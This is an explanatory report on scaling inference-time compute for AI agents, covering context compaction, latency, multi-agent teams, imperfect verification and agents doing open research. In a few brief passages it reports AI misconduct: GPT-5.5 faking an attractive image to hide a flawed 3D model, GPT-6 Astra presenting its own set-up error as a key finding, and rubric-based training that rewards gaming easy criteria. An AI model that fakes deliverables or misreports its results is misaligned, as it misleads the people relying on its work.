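*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a scaffold stores a long text outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, print short extracts and pass sections to further model calls, which can do the same with their own sections. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this method to a stack, in which the model sees only the subproblem on top and returns its answer to the level below.

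*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which GPT-5-mini used this method to outperform the larger GPT-5 on hard long-context tests at a lower cost per query. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of recursion greatly improved accuracy on complex questions, but it lowered accuracy on simple retrieval, where an ordinary call already does well. The models also made redundant calls, which used many more tokens and took much longer.

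With this method, the model doesn't see the whole text at once. It has to guess which words to search for or how to divide the material, so it can miss a connection between two passages that no single call reads together. The method also works better for text that exists at the start, such as a large document collection, than for reasoning that an agent is still producing.

### What 100 million tokens buy

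An agent re-reads its record at every call, so new text makes up only a small share of a budget that counts all tokens. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and the rest returned by its tools. Suppose also that the agent compacts the record to a 13,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens. The record then averages about 71,500 tokens, and a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,400 calls. These calls add 2.8 million new tokens, of which the model writes about 700,000. The other 97% or so of the budget goes to re-reading, and the agent compacts its record more than 20 times.

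With a million-token window and compaction at 650,000 tokens, the same budget would cover only about 316 calls and 632,000 new tokens, so compaction would never happen. A larger window therefore preserves more detail but uses up the budget faster. Without compaction, new tokens grow only with the square root of the budget, so an agent needs 100 times as many total tokens to do 10 times as much work. With regular compaction, new work grows in proportion to the budget, but so does the number of summaries that can go wrong.

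Re-reading context costs less per token when the provider reuses the cache. DeepSeek stores the compressed cache on disk, so when a new request begins with the same text, that text doesn't have to be processed again. In one of its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that an agent pays the lower price for 80% of its input tokens. Compaction interrupts this saving because the new summary is not yet in the cache.

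### Ceiling, cost or source of errors

The context window is a hard limit on a single call but not on a whole task. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on command-line tasks were still rising at budgets far beyond one window. Tasks that run past one window are still limited by cost and error, and the failures in Chen and colleagues' test show both.

When a summary left out something critical, agents in failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work they had already finished. This mainly wastes compute, because an agent with more compute could redo the work and continue. Other summaries presented a tentative guess as an established fact. This error appeared in 57% of the runs that failed early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. More compute helps less with this error, because an agent that believes it has the answer has no reason to keep looking.

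If every compaction carried the same independent risk, the formula for compounding errors would apply to compactions instead of steps. Even at the best summariser's 68.5%, only 22% of tasks would survive four compactions. Agents in ordinary use can do better by rereading files, running tests and correcting a bad summary. The window limit therefore mostly adds work in software and similar tasks, where agents can still check the results of earlier steps. It is more likely to limit long investigations whose findings exist only in the record.

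Better summaries would reduce the errors, and developers have begun to train models to write them. *RECAP* points out that this training is difficult because the reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which of many summaries helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues tested only one compaction per task, so their results do not show how the losses build up over the 20 or more compactions in a run of 100 million tokens.

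## Does waiting time set a limit, and can parallel work get round it?

Each token a model writes depends on all the earlier ones, so the model must write a chain of reasoning in order, and a longer chain takes longer. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours, 100 million take 11.6 days and a billion take 116 days. Brown describes this kind of reasoning as inherently serial and expects the delay to become a bottleneck eventually.

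Those times cover only the tokens a model writes, while budgets in total tokens also count those it reads. Reading is much faster because the chips can process a whole prompt at once. An agent that writes 500 tokens per call and compacts its record when it reaches 130,000 tokens writes only about 700,000 of every 100 million total tokens. Writing them takes just under two hours at 100 tokens a second. Reading and running programs take additional time.

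At the largest token budgets, waiting time becomes a serious problem even for agents. Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The same agent would write 70 million tokens on that budget, which would take eight days, so it would run out of time before it used all its tokens. A model that reasons at length without tools faces the same wait on a far smaller budget, because it writes nearly all of its tokens itself.

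### Faster chips

The leading models usually generate fewer than 100 tokens a second. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 52 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 62 to 79, depending on the settings.

Companies also sell faster service at a higher price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. Specialised hardware can give a larger speedup. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips and generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

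| Tokens written | 50 a second | 100 a second | 750 a second | 3,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 22 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 100 million | 23 days | 11.6 days | 1.5 days | 9.3 hours |
| 1 billion | 231 days | 116 days | 15 days | 3.9 days |

The last column is a target. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs say they plan to reach up to 3,000 tokens a second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*. At 750 tokens a second instead of 50, a chain of reasoning can be about 1.2 orders of magnitude longer in the same time, and 3,000 would add another 0.6.

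Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on the Cerebras website, explains where the speed comes from. Ordinary graphics chips have to fetch a large model's parameters from memory again for each token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras spreads the model over several chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of fast memory, so that the parameters stay in place. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a system in which Nvidia's chips process the prompt and Cerebras's generate the reply.

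Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol on the fast chips answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Cerebras ran this comparison itself and used two different models. The questions are independent, so 2,500 copies of the slower model running in parallel could have finished in the time its longest answer took.

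The company's other test is more informative. On GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one, well short of 14 times.

### Amdahl's law

A rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl published in 1967 can account for that gap. If a share s of the work takes as long as before and the rest goes N times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

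Putting 14 and 5.6 into the formula gives an s of about 12%. This is the estimated share of the original time spent on things the new chips did not speed up, presumably running programs and loading files. If it is right, even instant token generation would make the tasks less than nine times faster. The estimate is rough because 14 is the maximum speed-up that OpenAI advertises.

The same formula applies when N agents share the work and s is the part that must be done in order.

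| Share done in order (s) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | under 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | under 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | under 2 times |

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of agents can speed up the whole task more than tenfold. *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) notes that a speed-up beyond about 100 requires the sequential share to be extremely small.

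The law also limits how much compute a task can use before a deadline. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain can reach 8.6 million tokens in a day. If those are the 10% that must happen in order, the whole task can use at most about 86 million written tokens, however many agents share the rest. At 750 tokens a second, the limit is about 650 million. The limit rises further if the serial share shrinks as the project grows, which is plausible when a bigger budget mostly goes to checking more files or making more attempts at the same proof.

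Agents also have to coordinate. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this by adding an efficiency E to the formula, so that N agents count as only N × E. With s at 10% and E at 50%, ten agents give a 3.6-fold speed-up instead of 5.3-fold. If E stayed constant, a big enough team would still approach the tenfold limit. In practice, coordination may get harder as a team grows, and extra agents could then slow the work down. Well before that point, each extra agent adds little speed for the compute it uses. Even with perfect coordination, doubling the team from 10 to 20 raises the speed-up only from 5.3-fold to 6.9-fold.

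In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five agents on small programming projects. Each project had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. They assigned the subtasks in advance, which removed most of the need to coordinate.

When 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent, teams were on average 2.19 times faster than one agent. Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 1.8 times for two agents and 3.6 for five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this limit, while GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell further short. When 16 subtasks were interdependent, extra agents gave almost no speed-up. In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and ran into common distributed computing problems, including conflicting edits and time lost to messages.

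### Problems that resist splitting

Better planning can shrink the serial share of a project, but complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests that planning cannot always eliminate that share. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain. A hundred easy puzzles may need as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

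The formal definition uses a circuit that solves the problem. The circuit's width is how many operations it does at once, and its depth is how many must follow one another. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if, as the input grows, the width needs to grow only polynomially (like a fixed power of the input's size) and the depth only like a power of the logarithm of that size. They call all other problems inherently serial. A circuit can often be made shallower, but this requires exponentially greater width, which soon becomes impractical.

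Their examples include predicting where many colliding particles will end up, running certain cellular automata (grids of cells that a simple rule updates row by row), making a sequence of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. According to the hypothesis, progress on such problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. That would help explain why written reasoning works, since one pass through a model has a fixed depth and each token the model writes adds another pass.

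The argument has limits, most of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. It concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that arise in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. For still harder problems, the bottleneck is the exponential amount of computation, whether it is done serially or in parallel. Liu and colleagues also have a proof only for certain decision problems, and their extension of the argument to mathematics is a hypothesis.

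Tools make the limit matter even less in practice. A model that needs to simulate colliding particles can write a program, which an ordinary processor runs in strict order at billions of steps a second. The remaining delay then comes from serial work that needs the model's judgement, such as reading the result of one experiment before designing the next.

### Voting and best-of-N

Separate attempts at the same question are the easiest work to run in parallel. The wait is only as long as the slowest attempt, however many there are. The difficulty is turning the extra attempts into a better answer.

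Majority voting is the first method to stop improving, at fewer than 100 samples according to Brown, because the vote soon settles on the model's most frequent answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question give the right answer, a fifth give the most common wrong one and the rest are scattered. A vote among 25 attempts already picks the right answer about 19 times in 20. If the proportions are reversed, the vote picks the wrong answer just as often, and a thousand more attempts only make that more likely. Once the votes have settled, the score equals the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right, and more samples can change the result only where the top answers are nearly tied.

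Published gains fit this. Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME by about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Voting among 80 raised the score of the best single-response model in Hariri and colleagues' data by only about 1.4 points per tenfold increase.

Best-of-N, which keeps the attempt that some scoring method ranks highest, can outperform voting because it can select a correct answer that few attempts reach. Brown thinks such methods have lower latency than a longer chain of reasoning but use compute less efficiently. One likely reason is that each attempt starts from scratch and can't use what the others have found.

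Parallel attempts also cannot replace the length a task requires. If a proof takes 50,000 tokens to find, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens will all fail. AISI found this effect on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. It therefore makes sense to lengthen each attempt until it has a real chance of success, and then to run more attempts.

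### Teams of agents

Agents in a multi-agent system can divide a task, exchange messages and check one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it, and in the decentralised design, the agents debated. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. Teams and single agents had the same cap on total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

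| Benchmark | Best team against one agent | Worst team against one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | −39% | −70% |

These percentages are relative changes. On Finance Agent, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator, and on PlanCraft it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent agents. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better and a centralised team did 19% worse.

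The records of the runs show why the extremes differ. To analyse a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while others go through company filings, and their findings can be combined. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent only has to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. The orchestrator split this among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Their messages used up steps that a single agent would have spent on the task.

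Kim and colleagues found that every multi-agent design added substantial overhead relative to a single agent: 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate, 285% with an orchestrator and 515% for the hybrid. The hybrid was never clearly the best design on the benchmarks where they give its score, so the most elaborate coordination did not justify its extra overhead.

They also found that extra agents helped little or made results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That would mean better models gain less from working in teams, at least until evaluators give them harder tasks. The 45% threshold is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model that explains only 37% of the variation in results, and because the benchmarks with high single-agent scores include those whose tasks are hard to divide among agents. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the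 researchers used only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task changes a score by 5 percentage points. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now a year or more old.

A single agent may be able to achieve some of the gains reported for teams. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent selecting skills as needed performed similarly to a team of specialists, with far fewer tokens and less delay. The agent starts picking the wrong skills when its library holds too many similar ones. Kim and colleagues also cite work that chose a system's design for each query and matched the performance of other systems at 6% to 45% of the cost.

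The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the subject. *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025) measured the improvement per extra token as teams grew beyond three agents. The improvement was larger for health and law questions than for mathematics, where additional agents brought only marginal gains.

Brown expects there will eventually be billions of persistent agents that specialise and share knowledge much as people do. A test with five agents on a small programming project is weak evidence for or against this, but it suggests that the gains will come first in work that people already divide among themselves, such as searching, checking and gathering evidence.

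### Runs that outlast the model

Longer runs take longer to test, and extra agents can't shorten the wait. Brown says the only way to know for sure what a model can do, or how it behaves, after a month of continuous work is to run it for a month. Running a hundred copies for a day shows only what happens in the first day.

Companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, according to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most eleven weeks later. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra would take 231 days to write a billion tokens, about three times that interval. The model would be several versions out of date by the time a test of such a run ended.

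Developers face the same delay when they try to improve long runs. If one trial of a scaffold takes a month, a team can complete only two in sequence before an eleven-week cycle ends, compared with dozens if each trial takes an afternoon. Methods for very long work may therefore improve more slowly than models do, even if there is no fixed ceiling.

Evaluators can project from shorter runs, as Brown recommends for safety tests. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and it can miss failures that only appear late, such as a wrong conclusion that enters the record at the twentieth compaction. Testing from a saved point partway through a long run would expose some of these failures sooner, but someone still has to produce the first part of the run.

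Waiting time constrains users less than evaluators, because users can switch models partway through a run. The state of an agent's work consists of text and files, which a scaffold can pass to a newer or faster model. Someone planning a 116-day run would otherwise have to choose between starting now and waiting eleven weeks for a successor, and waiting would save time only if the new model needed less than a third as long. Switching avoids that choice, but a full-length test of either model alone would not cover the combined run.

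## Does extra compute help when answers cannot be checked?

Separate attempts are easy to run in parallel, but someone or something then has to pick the right answer. Extra compute is much better at producing a right answer than at identifying it. In Hariri and colleagues' data, the best single-response model wrote the right answer at least once in 80 attempts on about 13% of the problems where a vote among those attempts missed it.

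### What a perfect check would be worth

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) estimates how much models could gain if they could always pick the best of their answers. The team tested four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions, calendar planning and mazes. Each model answered every question five times. The team compared the average score with a "best-of-five" score, which counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right.

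The next table shows some of the results on GPQA's science questions and on 3SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions.

| Model | 3SAT, average | 3SAT, best of five | GPQA, average | GPQA, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 13.0% | 35.1% | 48.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (conventional) | 23.6% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 74.7% |
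| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 61.8% | 85.8% | 76.8% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 81.3% | 95.2% | 73.0% | 85.4% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 88.9% | 98.4% | 76.7% | 90.4% |

Perfect selection among answers raised every model's score on every benchmark, and making up to 50 times as many calls raised scores further. The gains shrank as problems got harder. On GPQA, the weakest model's best-of-five score came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average, but on 3SAT the gap was 70 points.

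Balachandran and colleagues read the narrow gap on GPQA as a sign that training a conventional model to pick its best answer could bring it close to the reasoning models. A simpler explanation is that GPQA is multiple choice. Five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4o's 74.2%. The other task with a narrow gap, a set of questions about maps, is also multiple choice. The gap was wide on 3SAT, route-planning and two mathematics benchmarks, where the model has to construct the answer.

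The study's perfect verifier is also more realistic for some tasks than for others. A short program can check a proposed 3SAT solution almost instantly, so anyone could get the best-of-five gain in practice. For a chemistry question, the perfect verifier is the answer key, and a person who had the key would not need the model. In the study's other method, a model given the right answer criticised a wrong one without revealing the solution. Scores rose substantially, but ordinary users cannot supply that kind of feedback.

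### How good does a check have to be?

Most real checks are neither perfect nor worthless. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, a right answer passes the check with probability t, and a wrong answer passes with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and the denominator is the chance that an attempt passes, right or wrong. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 on a hard problem, and the check passes every right answer and only 1 in 1,000 wrong ones. Out of 10 million attempts, 1,000 are right and all of them pass. About 9,999 of the 9,999,000 wrong attempts also pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

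More attempts do not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. They only make it more likely that at least one answer is accepted. In this example, a system that stops at the first accepted answer needs about 900 attempts on average, and that answer is wrong 91% of the time.

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | f = 1 in 10 | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 1,000 |
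|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right, assuming the check accepts every right answer. A check that also accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers is good enough for a problem the model solves half the time, but nearly useless for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

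Each tenfold increase in attempts mostly adds problems whose p is ten times smaller. For the same share of accepted answers to be right on those problems, f must also fall tenfold. A check that passes 1 wrong answer in 1,000 supports about a thousandfold increase in attempts. Beyond that, most of the answers it accepts on the newly reachable problems are wrong, even if coverage is still rising.

A weak check can still save a great deal of work when a person can make the final decision. In the example, 10,000 attempts leave about 11 accepted answers, of which one on average is right. Someone who can judge those 11 instead of all 10,000 benefits a lot from the extra compute, but the benefit is much smaller if each judgement takes an expert several days.

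The formula treats f as one fixed number, but errors in a check tend to repeat. If a test suite has no test for a certain bug, every program with that bug passes, so f may be close to zero on most problems and close to 1 on a few. Running the same check again does not help on those few problems. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the share of right answers in the example from 9% to 99%.

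Sequential scaling depends less on outside checks. If longer reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the user benefits without having to choose among candidates. When nobody can check the answers, this is the main way extra compute can help, and it works only if the model reasons well in that field.

### Checks in different fields

The quality of checks differs enormously between fields, and so does the cost of making them.

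| Field | Usual check | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program such as Lean | The formal statement differs from the one the mathematician meant |
| Code with tests | A test suite | No test covers the bug, or a test passes at random |
| Proof in ordinary language | An expert or another model reads it | The reader overlooks a gap |
| Medicine | A physician, or a checklist that physicians wrote | The checklist omits something important, or the grader misapplies it |
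| Writing | A reader's judgement | Polished prose hides weak content, and readers disagree |
| Open-ended research | Expert review, then years of follow-up work | Reviewers lack the time or expertise to find the flaw |

Formal proof has by far the lowest f, so it puts almost no limit on the number of attempts. It also lets people trust work that nobody could read. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports second-hand that Anthropic used Claude to cut a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check all 17.4 million lines, so people need to examine only the statement and the definitions behind it, and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

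Test suites are a weaker check. Some in SWE-bench Lite were unreliable, and even a suite that gives consistent results can miss a bug. Model grading of medical answers is weaker still, as AISI's trouble with its HealthBench grader showed.

Human experts are not a fully reliable check on research either. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer could exploit this by submitting many cheap AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. This is another form of the formula's problem, with the wrong answers hidden.

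Replacing the human judge with a model can make f much larger. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. People compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional, and they judged that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects.

The team also tried AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its actual score, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If the judges passed every good project, they also passed about one in eight of the bad ones, and only about a third of the work they accepted was good enough. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects, and the judges' score was about two and a half times that, which implies a similar error rate.

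The judges failed partly because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a flawed 3D model of a building and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software and inspect the geometry, which current agents do badly. A system that kept generating deliverables until one passed these judges would tend to select convincing fakes.

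### Agents on open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do with a large budget when no automatic check exists. They took the central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the tabular data reaching a model has drifted from the data it started with. An agent worked on each question without access to the original paper, and one of that paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

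The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning effort. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, and full web access. Both authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering without help, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after 5. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of its remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work.

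Checking was less of a problem than one might expect. The agents could consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The separate copy never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision, and its objections overlapped heavily with the authors' own. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could also start a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

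Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may recognise bad research better than agents produce good research. If so, a system could run many independent projects and keep the one reviewers rate highest. The evidence for this is thin, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, even though its f and t would both be zero. One of the outside tools also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

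The experiment did not vary the compute budget, so it does not show how results change with more compute. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the outcome. They think more reasoning within each call might help. In earlier trial runs on the same questions with reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and stopped days early. The team also revised the scaffold after those trials, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

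A further run fits their conclusion less well. The team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, and this agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It had used most of the money before it started to scale up a candidate solution, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It made many of the same mistakes, including running experiments too small to be conclusive, but a larger budget could plausibly have helped in this case.

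Three full runs are also too few to show much about what many attempts could achieve. If each run had a one-in-four chance of producing an acceptable paper, all three would fail 42% of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The paper discloses that some of the core team were publicly sceptical about imminent runaway AI progress. The team also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. These limitations cast more doubt on how far the result generalises than on the verdicts on these papers, which had basic flaws.

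### Everyday professional work

Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards for human employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading rubric. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

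The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Letting the agent run for longer might have made this worse, because it had no feedback from the task that its set-up was wrong, and any later experiments would have built on the mistake.

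In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on the institute's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's general capabilities index, so high scores on tests with answer keys had not yet led to acceptable work.

Like the study of research agents, these tests did not vary how much compute the models used. They show how far the models fell short in the set-ups Epoch AI chose, but not whether ten times the budget would have closed the gap. More compute seems most likely to help with the well-defined parts of the work, such as running extra analyses. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the house style, which looks like a failure of judgement that working longer would not necessarily fix.

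Extra attempts could still be worthwhile when people can judge the results quickly. An editor can look over ten charts in a minute and choose one, but ten research plans take far longer to compare, and the best may still be poor. Epoch AI has already partly automated basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. A person can spot the unacceptable ones at a glance.

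Average rubric scores can also make models look closer to producing acceptable work than they are. If a report has to meet 20 separate requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, about 12% of its reports will meet all 20. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark has 91 office tasks that require a model to sort through thousands of messy files and balance competing demands. As of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

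If a system had a reliable grader for each requirement, it could redo the parts that failed. Evaluators write grading rubrics before a test begins, but an employee with an ordinary assignment rarely has one, and working out what a good result would look like is often a large part of the job.

### Rewards without an answer key

Automatic checks also matter in training, because reasoning models learn to use long reasoning from tasks with automatic rewards. Math problems with known answers and code with tests easily supply millions of these rewards, but legal briefs and research plans do not.

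The formula for imperfect checks also applies to training. If 1% of attempts are right and the check passes 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. The damage can also grow during training, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes the check. Its wrong answers then become more likely to pass, which raises f. When a system uses a faulty check only to select an answer, the error affects only that answer.

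In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked on extending these rewards to tasks with no single right answer. One approach is to write a rubric for each task, have another model grade each item, and use the total as the reward. The main advantage is partial credit, which gives a model something to learn from even if it never produces a fully acceptable report. A pass-or-fail reward would score all of its drafts the same, but a rubric can distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the requirements from one that meets 40%.

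Partial credit also creates the main weakness, because a model can raise its total score by satisfying the easy items. Hong and colleagues warn that their scores may partly reflect this. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Training on the total score would reward polishing the suggestions further, unless the rubric gave the experiments enough weight.

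It is still unclear whether a model can grade reliably enough. Rewarding the quality of reasoning worked in the audio-model experiment, but only on short reasoning and questions with known answers. The AI judges of freelance work were far too generous, but they ranked the AI models in the right order. This ranking is somewhat encouraging because training mainly requires knowing which of two attempts is better. However, ranking models by their averages over 240 projects is much easier than ranking two attempts at the same project.

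### Does the skill carry over?

Companies may not need rewards in every field if a model that learns to reason on mathematics and code also reasons better in other fields. The Microsoft results give this some support. The next table compares the average scores over five runs of OpenAI's conventional GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1.

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 7.3% | 73.3% |
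| Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics) | 26.9% | 67.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.1% | 76.7% |
| 3SAT (logical conditions) | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| TSP (finding the shortest route) | 10.2% | 45.8% |
| BA-Calendar (scheduling a meeting) | 27.9% | 86.1% |
| Maze (navigation) | 45.1% | 80.0% |
| SpatialMap (relative positions) | 66.4% | 83.8% |

The reasoning model was ahead on all eight, and its lead was almost as wide on scheduling as on competition mathematics. The favourable interpretation is that training on checkable problems teaches general habits, such as working through cases and going back after a mistake, that help with any task that takes several steps. If so, longer reasoning would also raise p in fields where no one can write an automatic reward.

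The same study also supports a more cautious reading, that the training of reasoning models improves the kinds of reasoning it covers and helps less the more a task differs from them. The models' performance varied widely from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched o1 on some benchmarks but fell well behind on 3SAT and Omni-MATH. On the maze questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.5%, below the 56.5% of Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. Within GPQA, all the reasoning models did worse on chemistry and biology than on physics, even though they used more tokens on the chemistry and biology questions.

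Both readings are based on tasks with answer keys. Scheduling a meeting involves very different subject matter from an olympiad problem, but a program can still check the result, and a developer could have trained on similar puzzles. Companies do not always publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell how far a given skill generalized beyond the training tasks. GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in ways other than reasoning training.

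The Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, offers relevant but indirect evidence. Its best score rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, roughly double what Opus 4.8 achieved, so progress has reached work that has no simple automatic reward. However, the Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger scaffolds, and the models had also improved in many ways. To isolate the contribution of longer reasoning, evaluators would have to run one model at several levels of effort on the same projects and have people judge the results.

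## Can further training keep moving the plateau outward?

If a model's score stops rising at 5 million tokens, giving it 50 million won't help, but a developer can train a successor that plateaus at a higher score or a larger budget. The newer models in AISI's tests generally scored higher, and on several benchmarks they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. How much further inference-time scaling can raise capabilities therefore depends partly on how much more training developers can afford and how much each further round helps.

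### Trading training for inference

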